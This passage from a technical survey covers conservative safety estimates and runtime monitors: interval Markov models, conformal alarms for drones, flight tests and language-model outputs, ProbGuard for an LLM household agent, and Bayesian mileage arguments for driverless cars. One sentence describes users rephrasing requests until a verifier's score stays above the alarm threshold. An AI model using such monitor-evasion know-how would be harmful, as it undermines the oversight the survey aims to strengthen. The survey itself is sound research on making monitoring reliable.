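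Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, the true probability of safety lies between the lowest and highest values that the model allows, so the lowest value is a conservative estimate. The probability 1 − α refers to the collection of the data, so an engineer who collects misleading images gets a model that may overstate safety in every run until someone refits it. Averaged over all the data sets she might have collected, the true probability of safety is at least the average estimate minus α.

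This guarantee assumes that the fitted curve doesn't understate how much the detection probability changes within a box. The stated confidence doesn't include the risk that this assumption fails. Even if the true probabilities follow an S-shaped curve, a curve fitted to limited data may be too flat, and if the detection rate drops suddenly at one distance, a smooth curve will understate the drop. The method usually leaves some slack, because it adds the full spread on both sides while the average tends to lie near the middle of the range. In the 10-metre box in the table, a fitted curve half as steep as the true one would still be enough. Cleaveland and colleagues say the assumption largely held in their case studies and leave its theory to future work.

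### The braking tests

For a test with known probabilities, they replaced the detector with a weighted coin flip that succeeds at distance x with probability

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.1(x − 35))).

This is 0.18 at 50 metres, 0.5 at 35 metres and 0.95 at 5 metres. The car started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second, so without braking it would hit the obstacle in 2.5 seconds. They compared the frequency of safety in simulation with the range that each model allowed:

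- The full method's range contained the observed frequency at every box width they tried.
- Without the enlargement step, the range contained it only for very small boxes.
- A baseline with neither confidence intervals nor enlargement behaved much the same, but with narrower ranges.
- A model that took its intervals directly from the logistic regression gave nearly the same results as one that used the true detection probabilities.

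The last result makes the logistic regression look better than it is, because the true probabilities followed exactly the kind of curve it fits. With a real detector, its confidence intervals covered the detection rates less often than they should have. The intervals account for uncertainty about which S-shaped curve fits best, but a real detector's detection rates may not follow any such curve. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore use the regression only to measure how much the detection rate changes within a box.

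They also varied the size of the enlargement. A larger one can only lower the worst-case estimate, because the model checker then searches more detection probabilities for the worst case. An engineer who distrusts the fitted curve can therefore double the enlargement and accept a lower estimate.

For the more realistic test, they used YOLO11, a neural network that detects objects in images, in the CARLA driving simulator. The car crashed in 330 of 500 runs, so it stayed safe 34% of the time. They report that their model was conservative in the experiments and that the simpler baselines were not.

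A test with so many crashes provides little evidence about high estimates. With 500 runs, the true probability of safety could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 38%, and an operator would never let such a car drive. In practice, the estimates that matter are above 0.99. At that level, the model would need far more test images, and the researchers would need far more runs to check it.

### When one missed frame leads to another

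The braking model assumes that, at a given distance, the detector's chance of missing the obstacle in one frame doesn't depend on whether it missed the obstacle in the previous frame. But real camera frames taken a fraction of a second apart look almost the same, so a detector that misses an obstacle because of glare will probably miss it again in the next frame.

Suppose the detector from the opening example really does miss 5% of obstacles, but 80% of misses lead to another miss in the next frame. It then misses three frames in a row with probability 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.032, so the chance of detecting the obstacle within three frames is 0.968. The supposedly cautious estimate of 0.998 understates the chance of missing the obstacle in all three frames by a factor of 16. The estimate is too high whenever more than about 20% of misses lead to another, compared with 5% if frames are independent.

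Without any assumption about how frames are related, 0.874 is still a valid lower bound on the probability of detection within three frames, because detecting the obstacle in the first frame counts as detecting it within three. However, this bound ignores the later frames. A less conservative approach is to record whether the detector missed the previous frame and estimate a separate detection rate for each case. This needs more data, especially for frames that follow a miss, which are rarer.

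Dependence among test images can also make the confidence bound too high. If the 100 test images came from 20 drives of five images each, and the detector found the obstacle in either all or none of the images from each drive, the 95 detections amount to 19 successes in 20 trials. The lower bound falls from 0.874 to 0.71.

### A monitor that can't see the state

Glare that lasts for several frames is an example of a hidden state, which the monitor can't observe directly but which affects the sensor readings it receives. A hidden Markov model represents a system with hidden states as a set of states, with probabilities for which state it starts in and for how it moves from one state to the next. The next state depends only on the present one. Each state also has probabilities for the sensor readings it may produce.

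*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues, 2026) builds monitors from models of this kind. Its main example is a plane about to land while vehicles cross the runway. The state includes the vehicles' true positions, but the monitor receives only the positions that the plane's sensors report.

Their monitors output risk, meaning the probability of a failure within a set number of steps, so a cautious monitor errs on the high side. They define two kinds:

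- The ideal monitor outputs the exact probability of failure given all the readings so far. No other monitor that uses only the readings has a lower mean squared error.
- A cautious monitor outputs at least as high a risk as the ideal monitor for every possible sequence of readings.

Skurka and colleagues make the monitor cautious by replacing the probabilities of starting states and moves with intervals. The monitor then outputs the highest risk that any model within those intervals gives for the readings. If the true model is within the intervals, this output is at least as high as the ideal monitor's, which is the risk under the true model.

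A small system adapted from their example shows the calculation. It starts in a state that always produces a blue reading. From there it moves either to a failed state, with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, or to a harmless one. Both produce an orange reading. The failed state is permanent, while the harmless state leads back to the start half the time. Suppose the true probability of moving to the failed state is 0.2.

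After the readings blue and orange, the ideal monitor puts the risk of having failed at 0.2 and the interval monitor puts it at 0.3. A second orange reading makes failure more likely, because a harmless system would have returned to blue half the time. The ideal monitor's output rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33,

while the interval monitor uses 0.3 and outputs

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.46.

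These are equivalent to safety estimates of 0.67 and 0.54. The gap between the two monitors has grown from 0.10 to 0.13, although the intervals are the same, so the output can be more or less conservative than you would expect from the width of the intervals.

### How "cautious" relates to "conservative"

A "cautious" monitor is conservative in the stronger, situation-level sense, where the situation is the whole sequence of readings. It is therefore also conservative by the frequency definition. A monitor that is conservative by the frequency definition need not be cautious, as with monitor E, which output 0.74 in both good and bad conditions. The ideal monitor is calibrated because it outputs the exact probability of failure for every sequence.

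Even a monitor that meets the stronger demand assigns the same risk to hidden states that produce the same readings. For example, if glare hides a vehicle on the runway and the readings are identical to those from a clear runway, the ideal monitor gives both cases the same risk.

This approach also avoids the gap in the water tank theorem. The tank monitor relies on a filter's probabilities for the present state, and its proof assumes that those probabilities are calibrated in a strong sense. The interval monitor doesn't need this assumption because it takes the worst case over both the system's present state and what happens next.

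### The 2026 experiments

Skurka and colleagues tested their method on simulated systems whose true models they knew, so they could compare their monitor's output with the ideal monitor's for each sequence of readings. This is a stricter check than a reliability diagram, which pools all cases with similar estimates. The airport model had 1,170 states, and the monitor used 15 readings to estimate the risk over the next 25 steps. A model of two robots, one of which observes the other, had 1,001 states. The third system was the game of snakes and ladders, where reaching the last square counted as "failure".

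They also ran versions in which they withheld some of the system's variables from the learning program. The true model is then not among those the program can learn, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The table gives miss rates and false-alarm rates, each averaged over all alarm thresholds from 0 to 1. Regression and the conformal method learn to predict risk from data without a model of the system.

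| Monitor | Airport: misses / false alarms | Airport, some variables withheld | Snakes and ladders, some variables withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.725 / 0.164 | 0.713 / 0.167 | 0.689 / 0.043 |
| Intervals | 0.713 / 0.174 | 0.675 / 0.197 | 0.671 / 0.053 |
| Regression | 0.748 / 0.165 | 0.754 / 0.172 | 0.866 / 0.063 |
| Conformal | 0.383 / 0.503 | 0.317 / 0.591 | 0.506 / 0.493 |

The miss rates are high even for the ideal monitor because they are averaged over a range of thresholds, including some so high that hardly any case sets off an alarm. Averaged this way, the miss rate equals 1 minus the average risk estimate in the unsafe cases. So in the airport cases that turned out unsafe, the ideal monitor had given an average risk of about 0.28, which was as high as the readings justified.

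The interval monitor had a slightly lower miss rate than the ideal monitor in all three columns and a slightly higher false alarm rate, as a cautious monitor should. The conformal method had a much lower miss rate but raised about three times as many false alarms at the airport. In snakes and ladders, its two rates add up to almost exactly 1, so it did no better than a monitor that ignores the readings. Skurka and colleagues attribute its poor results to its design, which assumes that the system's movements aren't random.

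For the two robots, they compared the interval monitor with one that used a single estimated probability for each move. The single-number monitor's average rates (0.761 and 0.171) were almost the same as the ideal monitor's (0.761 and 0.170), but it underestimated the risk for almost half of the sequences. The interval monitor, with average rates of 0.706 and 0.214, almost always overestimated the risk. An engineer who looked only at the averages would prefer the single-number monitor and wouldn't notice how often it underestimated the risk.

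Most of those underestimates were small. To show that they can be large, Skurka and colleagues built a system with 15 sections that become steadily harder to reach, so the learning program gets few examples of the later ones. If a dangerous move has a probability of 0.2 and the data include only five visits to the state before it, there is a 33% chance that none of those visits led to the move. A single-number model would then give the move a probability of 0. In the experiment, the single-number monitor rated some very risky sequences as nearly safe, while the interval monitor overestimated their risk because its intervals in those sections were still wide.

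In snakes and ladders with some variables withheld, the interval monitor underestimated the risk for some sequences, though for fewer than the single-number monitor did. On the two largest airport models, with 10,760 and 21,520 states, no method learned a reasonable monitor. The interval monitor still erred on the safe side, but its estimates were far from the ideal ones. The interval monitor is also slower. In a larger model of the robots, with 2,161 states, it took about 20 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 1.8 for the single-number monitor.

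### How fast the margin should shrink

The proof that the interval monitor is cautious assumes that the true probabilities lie inside the intervals. In the braking study, the corresponding assumption holds with a stated confidence, but that confidence does not cover the fitted curve. Skurka and colleagues use a learning rule that is certain to reach the true probabilities with unlimited data, but it gives no confidence level for the intervals it produces from finite data.

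Each interval starts out almost as wide as possible, and the rule treats its ends as if they came from n earlier trials. After N new trials with k successes, an end I moves to

(n × I + k) / (n + N).

The rule uses a smaller n when the new data conflict with the old interval, so that it adapts faster. If all the data arrive together and don't conflict with the old interval, its width is multiplied by n / (n + N), so it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. Sampling error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, so with enough data the interval becomes narrower than the error it is supposed to cover.

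The table compares the two approaches for a true success probability of 0.95. The learned interval starts at 0.01 to 0.99 with n = 10. The first three columns assume that exactly 95% of trials succeed.

| Trials | 99% Clopper-Pearson lower bound | Lower end of the learned interval | Chance that the learned lower end is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.874 | 0.865 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0.932 | 0.941 | 8% |
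| 10,000 | 0.945 | 0.949 | 33% |

The Clopper-Pearson bound is too high at most 1% of the time in every row. With 10,000 trials, when the learned lower end is too high, it is usually off by less than 0.002. That error is harmless for many purposes, but not when a failure requires several rare events in succession. It probably had little effect on the experiments, where the intervals for rarely visited states stayed wide.

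The rule for when to stop learning doesn't detect this problem. To use data efficiently, the program collects more examples in the parts of the model where the lowest and highest possible risks are far apart, and it stops when the average distance between them is small enough. In the larger robot model with some variables withheld, this targeted sampling reduced the average distance to the ideal monitor's output from 0.075 to 0.047. But a narrow range shows only that the models within the intervals give similar risks, and those risks can all be too low.

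An engineer could fix this by using Clopper-Pearson intervals for the hidden Markov model as well. The smaller airport model has 5,557 possible moves, so 99% confidence overall would require each interval to have a chance of less than 2 in a million of being wrong. For 95 successes in 100 trials, the lower bound would then be about 0.78, compared with 0.874 for a single interval. The monitor would be conservative with 99% confidence, provided the list of states is complete and the trials are independent.

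More data doesn't remove all of the margin in the braking model either. The allowance for limited data shrinks towards zero, but the allowance for change within a box stays the same unless the engineer also makes the boxes narrower. With 100 times as many images, she can make the boxes narrower and still shrink the allowance for limited data.

Collecting more data in clear weather, however, does not make the intervals valid in fog. Peper, Miao and colleagues address this in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision based Autonomy* with interval models whose guarantee adapts to the conditions in which the system runs. They tested the approach on synthetic perception and on the mountain car, and report safety bounds that are rigorous and tight.

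## Image-controlled cars, drones and language models, with bounds from held-out data

The monitors for the water tanks, the braking car and the runway relied on a model of the system. Engineers usually have no such model when a neural network steers a car from camera images or when a language model writes text. They can still collect cases with known outcomes and use them to limit how often a monitor is wrong. Conformal methods do this by ranking these held-out cases.

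### Choosing a threshold from ranked scores

Suppose a program scores each flight of a drone, with lower scores for flights that look more dangerous. An engineer wants an alarm that misses at most 20% of the flights that will end in a crash. She takes nine flights that crashed, none of which she used to build the program, and ranks their scores:

0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.19, 0.26, 0.34, 0.41, 0.63.

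She sets the alarm to sound at any score at or below 0.41, the eighth-lowest of the nine scores. If a tenth flight that will crash comes from the same conditions as the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The alarm sounds in eight of those places, so the chance of a miss is 20%.

With N held-out unsafe runs and an acceptable miss rate ε, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. The argument works for any score, good or bad, and assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the N + 1 runs is equally likely. If k exceeds N, the alarm must sound in every run. A miss rate of 5% therefore requires at least 19 unsafe runs, and a miss rate of 0.1% requires at least 999.

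The 20% miss rate is an average over all the sets of nine flights the engineer might have collected. The one threshold she gets has a 44% chance of having a true miss rate above 20%. To be 99% sure that a threshold misses at most 5% of unsafe runs, she needs at least 90 held-out unsafe runs, even if the alarm catches all of them.

Engineers use this kind of ranking to bound either the error of a stated probability, such as how far an estimate of 0.95 can be from the true frequency of safety, or the share of unsafe runs that set off no alarm. A bound on the error can lead to a conservative estimate, but a bound on missed alarms isn't enough by itself.

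### Recalibrating predictions for image-controlled cars

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, predict safety from recent camera images and control commands. They studied three systems:

- a simulated racing car, which is safe while it is on the track;
- a cart pole, which is a simulated cart balancing a pole, and is safe while the pole leans by at most 6 degrees;
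- a donkey car, which is a small physical car that has to stay in the right-hand lane.

The prediction covers a single moment, a given number of frames ahead, so a car that left the track and returned before then would count as safe.

Mao and colleagues trained eight predictors for each system. Some compute a probability directly from the images, while others first forecast future camera images and then evaluate them. They recalibrated each predictor on held-out data, using whichever of seven standard methods gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE). The table shows the ECE before and after recalibration, averaged over the eight predictors.

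| System (frames ahead) | Shortest horizon | Middle horizon | Longest horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car (60, 120, 180) | 0.108 → 0.008 | 0.139 → 0.008 | 0.196 → 0.015 |
| Cart pole (10, 20, 30) | 0.153 → 0.013 | 0.226 → 0.020 | 0.388 → 0.029 |
| Donkey car (30, 60, 90) | 0.106 → 0.058 | 0.172 → 0.091 | 0.254 → 0.121 |

Recalibration lowered the ECE in 71 of the 72 combinations of predictor, system and horizon. It helped the donkey car least, probably because that system had much less data. The team labelled just over 10,000 images for it, whereas the racing car had 60,000 cases for recalibration alone.

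A few of the reported figures can't be right. A Brier score can't be lower than the square of the ECE, because the average squared error in a bin is at least the square of the average error. But for one cart pole predictor the paper reports an ECE of 0.739, whose square is 0.546, and a Brier score of 0.190. Eight of the 144 pairs of figures break this rule, six of them from before recalibration, so the size of the improvement from recalibration is less certain than it appears in the table.

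The ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Mao and colleagues plotted one racing car predictor that was overconfident at estimates above 0.5 before recalibration, and they describe this pattern as common. They report no signed measure such as the conservative calibration error (CCE), so we can't tell how much overconfidence remained after recalibration.

### A bound on the calibration error

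Mao and colleagues then used a conformal method to limit the remaining error:

1. Sort a fresh set of held-out cases by their estimates and split them into bins of equal size.
2. Draw N cases at random from one bin, putting each case back before drawing the next.
3. Record the gap between the average estimate in this sample and the share of its cases that were safe.
4. Repeat this M times, rank the gaps and take the one in position (M + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the bound for that bin.

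They set α to 0.05, so by their theorem the gap in one more sample, drawn from the same bin in the same way, will be within the bound with probability at least 95%. The bounds averaged 0.092 for the racing car, 0.041 for the cart pole and 0.063 for the donkey car. On test data, the measured errors fell within these bounds 96.2%, 96.1% and 98.5% of the time, respectively.

The theorem covers new samples from the held-out bin, but an operator cares about new runs of the car. Resampling the same bin adds no information about the true frequency of safety. Suppose a bin holds 100 cases with an estimate of 0.95, and 95 of them were safe. If the true frequency is 0.90, there is about a 6% chance of seeing at least 95 safe cases. Samples of 10,000 draws from this bin would then give a bound of about 0.004, even though the estimate would be too high by 0.05.

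Smaller samples give wider bounds, because the share of safe cases varies more from sample to sample. That probably explains why the racing car's average bound was several times its ECE, and why the bounds did well on the test data. The tests are good evidence that these bounds were wide enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### When subtracting the bound works

Subtracting a limit on overestimation makes an estimate conservative, but only if the limit holds for the cases in which the operator will use the estimate. For bounds like these, that requires four things:

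- The bound has to limit the error for new runs as well as for new samples from the old ones. A Clopper-Pearson lower bound on the share of safe cases in the bin would do this.
- It has to hold in every bin at once, so with ten bins, 95% confidence overall requires 99.5% in each.
- The monitor should output a single value for each bin, namely the average estimate minus the bound. If it subtracts the bound from each estimate separately, the highest estimates in the bin may still be too high.
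- The new runs have to come from the same conditions as the held-out ones.

The margin can rule out high estimates. If the racing car's top bin had the average bound of 0.092, no estimate could be above 0.908. Mao and colleagues limit errors in both directions, but safety only requires a limit on overestimation, which would allow a smaller margin.

### A lower estimate from one imaginary failure

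In *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions*, Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel (2026) build an interval around a calibrated prediction of any numerical outcome, such as the size of an insurance claim. A prediction is expectation-calibrated if the average outcome among cases with prediction p is p. For an outcome coded 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, this is the ordinary definition of calibration.

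In the safe-or-unsafe case, their method adds the new run to the held-out cases and fits an isotonic curve twice, once as if the new run had failed and once as if it had stayed safe. The two fitted values for the new run are the ends of the interval. One of them is the value the fit would give if we knew the real outcome, and Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel prove that this value is calibrated.

They also prove that the lower end satisfies the frequency definition of conservatism with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the accepted chance that the outcome falls outside the range the method starts from. A safe-or-unsafe outcome always lies between 0 and 1, so with that range α can be 0 and the lower end is certain to be conservative.

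However, the proof covers only frequencies among the held-out cases and the one new case. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel leave open whether the result extends to the whole population of runs, but in general it doesn't. For example, suppose 20 held-out cases all have the same score and each is safe with probability 0.9. The lower end is then the number of safe cases divided by 21. It is above 0.9 whenever at least 19 of the 20 are safe, which happens 39% of the time.

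The simplified Venn-Abers method that Allikivi and colleagues tested has the same weakness, because adding one imaginary failure lowers the estimate very little. After 999 safe cases out of 999, the lower end of its interval is 0.999, while the Clopper-Pearson lower bound at 99% confidence is 0.995.

### Missed alarms in flight tests

Test pilots fly demanding manoeuvres in aircraft whose properties engineers know only roughly. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that tells the pilot when to abort. A flight counts as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the alarm should sound at least 0.25 seconds before that happens.

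They simulated one manoeuvre, in which the pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. They varied the aircraft's properties at random within a known range until they had 50 unsafe flights. A linear model predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead from its last three recorded states. The score is the squared distance from the predicted state to the nearest unsafe example, minus the squared distance to the nearest safe one, so dangerous states get low scores. The threshold comes from the ranking rule.

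The method guarantees that, if a flight will become unsafe, the chance that the monitor hasn't raised an alarm by 0.25 seconds beforehand is at most ε. With 50 unsafe flights and an ε of 5%, the threshold is the 49th-lowest score. The lowest ε that can be guaranteed with 50 unsafe flights is about 2%. Feldman and colleagues built the monitor from ten different sets of simulated flights and tested it on 500 flights. Its average miss rate stayed below ε.

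The guarantee assumes the real aircraft is one more random draw from the simulated range. It covers only the warning, so it doesn't ensure that the pilot can recover in a quarter of a second.

During the flight, the monitor displays a number between 0 and 1 called a conformal p-value, which rises as the flight looks more dangerous. If 20 of the 50 unsafe flights had scores at least as high as the present one, the monitor displays 21/51, or 0.41. This number can differ greatly from the chance of failure, though a pilot could easily take 0.41 to mean 41%. For example, if the score carried no information and 30% of all flights were unsafe, flights with a reading of 0.02 would still fail 30% of the time.

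### Alarms for language models

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to text. While a language model writes, a verifier program scores the output so far, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. "Unsafe" can mean a harmful reply or a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. The monitor is named CRC after conformal risk control, the method that sets its threshold.

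The main experiments limit false alarms. The monitor uses the highest threshold for which

(false alarms + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where n is the number of held-out safe outputs. An appendix limits missed detections instead, using the lowest threshold that satisfies the same formula with misses among the held-out unsafe outputs. With 199 unsafe outputs and a limit of 5%, the threshold may miss at most nine of them. The drone alarm follows this rule too, because one miss in nine flights gives 2/10.

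These limits hold on average over the held-out sets the engineer might have drawn. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version, in which the limit holds for the chosen threshold with a stated confidence. This version needs a more cautious threshold and usually more data.

Limiting one kind of error does not limit the other. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the study, reports that with false alarms limited to 20%, the monitor caught about 99.5% of harmful outputs on a dataset for which the verifier had special training. It caught only 32% with a general-purpose verifier on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. When Schirmer and colleagues limited misses instead, low miss rates came with many false alarms.

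The guarantee holds even for a poor score. With a false-alarm limit of about 30%, a verifier trained to check mathematical reasoning caught over 90% of one model's wrong solutions. The model's own word-by-word probabilities, which take almost no computation to obtain, caught about half at the same false-alarm rate.

### Why a low miss rate is not a probability of safety

Let u be the share of runs that are unsafe, m the share of unsafe runs that the alarm misses, and f the share of safe runs that set off a false alarm. The probability that a run without an alarm is safe is

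(1 − u)(1 − f) / ((1 − u)(1 − f) + u × m).

Suppose the monitor misses 5% of unsafe runs and gives a false alarm in 20% of safe ones. If 1% of runs are unsafe, a run without an alarm is safe with probability 0.792 / 0.7925, or about 0.9994. If 30% are unsafe, the probability falls to 0.56 / 0.575, or about 0.974. If 60% are unsafe, it is about 0.914, so an operator who took the 5% miss rate to mean a 95% chance of safety would be overconfident.

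In the mathematics experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and an older model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, solved 26%. At the 20% false-alarm limit, the monitor caught about 75% of Claude's wrong solutions and 80% of Mistral's. If a fifth of the correct solutions set off false alarms, a solution without an alarm is correct with probability 0.97 for Claude but only 0.58 for Mistral, even though the monitor missed a smaller share of Mistral's errors.

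An engineer can use such a monitor to make a conservative estimate if she has upper limits on all three quantities, because the probability of safety after a run without an alarm falls when any of them rises. With limits of 30% for u, 5% for m and 20% for f, she can assign a safety probability of 0.974 to every run that ends without an alarm. The limits on m and f have to hold for the threshold in use, so limits that hold only on average over possible held-out sets aren't enough. The limit on u has to come from knowledge of where the system will run.

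### An estimated probability with no guarantee

ProbGuard estimates the probability that a system will stay safe and intervenes when the estimate falls below a threshold, but there is no guarantee that the estimate isn't too high. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) tests the method on simulated cars and on a household agent controlled by GPT-4o-mini, an older language model.

One rule for a household agent is that it must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. An engineer describes each moment by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard records runs of the agent and counts how often each state follows another. In the paper's example, the agent turned the stove on at the next step in 31 of the 184 times it was in the kitchen with the stove off,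 a probability of about 17%. A model checker then uses these probabilities to calculate the chance of never reaching the unsafe state.

In the household version, ProbGuard adds 1 to the count of every possible move so that moves missing from the data don't get a probability of zero. This raises the estimated probability of rare dangers, but it also lowers the estimate for near-certain ones. If all five recorded visits to a state led to failure and only one other move is possible, ProbGuard puts the probability of failure at 6/7, even if the other move never happens.

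For the cars, Wang and colleagues checked the threshold on driving scenarios that ended safely. A threshold of 0.3 caused no false alarms, 0.5 caused them in 75% of cases, and 0.7 caused them in all cases. They call 0.3 a practical choice, although it lets a car continue when the estimated chance of a violation is 69%. Average warning times at 0.3 ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds. The longest average they report, 38.66 seconds, came at 0.7.

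For the household agent, they compared several thresholds and two responses, halting the agent or prompting it to reconsider.

| Response | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halt below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halt below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Prompt to reconsider below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The monitor clearly prevented unsafe behaviour, but that doesn't show that its probabilities were right. Wang and colleagues call them well calibrated without reporting a calibration error or a reliability diagram. As a rough check from the table, if the runs missing from the "Halt below 0.9" row are the ones the monitor halted, about one in five of the runs it allowed to finish was unsafe. If its probabilities were exact, at most one in ten of those runs would be unsafe, because the monitor halts a run as soon as its risk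 goes above 10%. The percentages would fit 5 unsafe runs out of 25, so the excess could be due to chance.

The paper contains a theorem that limits the error in both directions, given enough recorded runs. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, the household agent would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs per model, depending on the task. The cars would need between 185 and 1,016 under a weaker version of the guarantee. Wang and colleagues used 30 for each and state that this is too few. Even if all 30 runs had been safe, the Clopper-Pearson lower bound at 99% confidence would be only 0.86.

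With enough runs, subtracting 0.1 would give a conservative estimate with 95% confidence, provided the future depends only on the present state. That assumption might fail if, for example, an agent that has already ignored one warning is more likely to ignore the next, and the theorem doesn't cover the resulting error.

### When conditions change

Every guarantee in this section assumes that new cases come from the same conditions as the held-out ones. For the drone alarm, this assumption makes the ten places in the ranking equally likely. If a new camera added 0.2 to every flight's score and the threshold stayed at 0.41, the alarm would miss four of the nine held-out crashes instead of one. Collecting more flights with the old camera would only make the engineer more certain of a threshold that is wrong for the new camera.

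If unsafe runs become more common but look the same as before, the guarantee of a 5% miss rate still holds, because it concerns only unsafe runs, but the monitor's stated probability of safety can become far too high. Suppose an estimate of 0.999 is exactly right when 1% of runs are unsafe. If 30% become unsafe, the correct figure for the same images is about 0.96.

A change in the kind of failure can break the miss-rate guarantee. Suppose the alarm misses 2% of failures by day and 20% by night, and a sixth of the held-out failures happened at night. The overall miss rate is 5%, but a car that drives only at night has a miss rate of 20%.

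Mao and colleagues measured a large effect of this kind in the predictors that forecast images, where an evaluator classifies each forecast image as safe or unsafe. The evaluator classified 0.4% of unsafe images as safe when they were normal racing car images, and 53% when they were heavily distorted forecasts. An adaptation step, which adjusts the network until its outputs are confident and consistent across altered copies of an image, reduced the 53% to 7%. But a network can be consistently wrong with high confidence, and the earlier error bounds apply to the adapted network only if the held-out cases went through the same step.

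They expect unfamiliar conditions to produce less certain estimates and therefore wider intervals. Their method doesn't ensure this, because it fixes the width for each bin in advance. If a predictor assigns 0.99 to an image unlike any it has seen, the image gets the same narrow interval as familiar cases in the top bin.

With language models, users can cause the change themselves. Someone who wants a harmful answer can keep rephrasing a request until the verifier's score stays above the threshold, and the held-out conversations don't represent such deliberate attempts. Interventions can also cause a change. ProbGuard learns from runs without a monitor, so its probabilities may no longer apply once it has prompted the agent to reconsider.

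The guarantee can also fail if the operator counts cases differently from the engineer. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) examines whether the score, the agent and the unit of deployment support the claims made for monitors that read a language model's internal activations. For example, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 20% per reply has an 89% chance of at least one false alarm in a conversation of ten replies, if false alarms are independent.

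Engineers can look for such changes by comparing recent outcomes with the monitor's estimates. However, when the monitor halts a run, they don't find out whether it would have stayed safe. They still see the failures it misses, but to measure the false-alarm rate they have to let some runs continue after an alarm or test them in simulation.

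## When a cautious assumption makes the estimate too optimistic

Engineers often try to make an estimate cautious by assuming a worse starting point, widening an uncertainty or lowering the estimate for one of the available actions. This worked in the braking model because the model checker searched all the detection probabilities in each interval for the lowest estimate of safety. Without a search or proof of that kind, a cautious input can make the result more optimistic.

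### How many clean miles a driverless car needs

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) ask in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* how far a driverless car must drive without a fatality before anyone can claim it is at least as safe as a human driver. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 10.9 fatalities per billion miles.

A widely cited study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used only evidence from the test drive. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver has a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a fatality, so RAND required 275 million fatality-free miles for 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe as a human driver. A Bayesian assessor can also use what she knew before the test, for example that engineers have verified the car's simple emergency-stop system. But she then needs a prior, which gives a probability to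 every possible fatality rate. Few people can fully justify a prior, and when a test has no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the details they had to invent.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the part of her belief that she can defend, and the method finds the prior that fits it and gives the most pessimistic conclusion. Suppose she is 90% confident that a self-driving car meets its engineering goal of being 100 times as safe as a human driver. If the test has no fatalities, the most pessimistic prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at the goal and 10% just above the human fatality rate, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to detect.

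Write h for the human fatality rate per mile and g for the goal. After n clean miles, the odds that the car is at least as safe as a human are then about

(0.9 / 0.1) × e^((h − g)n).

If the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car meets its goal, the car must drive 69 million miles to raise her confidence to 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. If she starts out only 10% confident, at odds of 1 to 9, it must drive 476 million. A conservative method can therefore require fewer miles than RAND's or more, depending on the prior belief. It is conservative only relative to that belief, so an assessor who had no good reason for her 90% will reach a conclusion that is too optimistic. For scale, the driverless car company Waymo had driven a little over 20 million miles when the study appeared.

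### A pessimistic prior for one question is optimistic for another

Zhao and colleagues warn that no single prior is the worst case for every quantity. An assessor might want to know her confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human, or the car's expected fatality rate. The table shows both after 10 million clean miles, with a 90% belief that the car meets its goal and two assumptions about a car that doesn't.

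| Assumed fatalities per billion miles if the car misses its goal | Confidence that it is at least as safe as a human | Expected fatalities per billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10.9 | 91% | 1.1 |
| 104 | 96% | 4.0 |

Assuming 104, nearly ten times the human rate, gives the worst case for the expected rate but makes the confidence too high. Ten million clean miles are fairly strong evidence against a car that dangerous, so an assessor who assumes 104 to be safe sees her confidence rise to 96% and accepts a claim that her stated belief doesn't support. Assuming 10.9 gives the lowest confidence but makes the expected rate almost four times too low. Using either prior for the wrong quantity therefore makes the car look safer.

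Which assumption is most pessimistic can also change when new evidence arrives. Suppose the claim is at most 4.12 fatalities per billion miles and the car has had one fatality. Zhao and colleagues calculate that it needs 3.88 billion miles for 95% confidence. The most pessimistic prior now assumes that a car that meets its goal is almost perfect. Such a car would hardly ever kill anyone, so the death becomes strong evidence that this car doesn't meet its goal. If we instead assume, as in the earlier example, that a car that meets its goal only just meets it, the formula gives only 1.09 billion miles.

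Favorable evidence can weaken a conservative claim. Suppose a car has driven 69 million clean miles in one city and the company wants to use it in another. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new city is no more dangerous, the car needs about 19 million more clean miles there. If she is 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, more than twice as many as in the first city. Beyond a certain point, extra clean miles in the first city raise the number needed in the second. This is because a very long clean record fits best with the car being almost perfectly safe in the first city, and the assessor can't rule out that the second city is different.

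### Satellites that look safer when tracking gets worse

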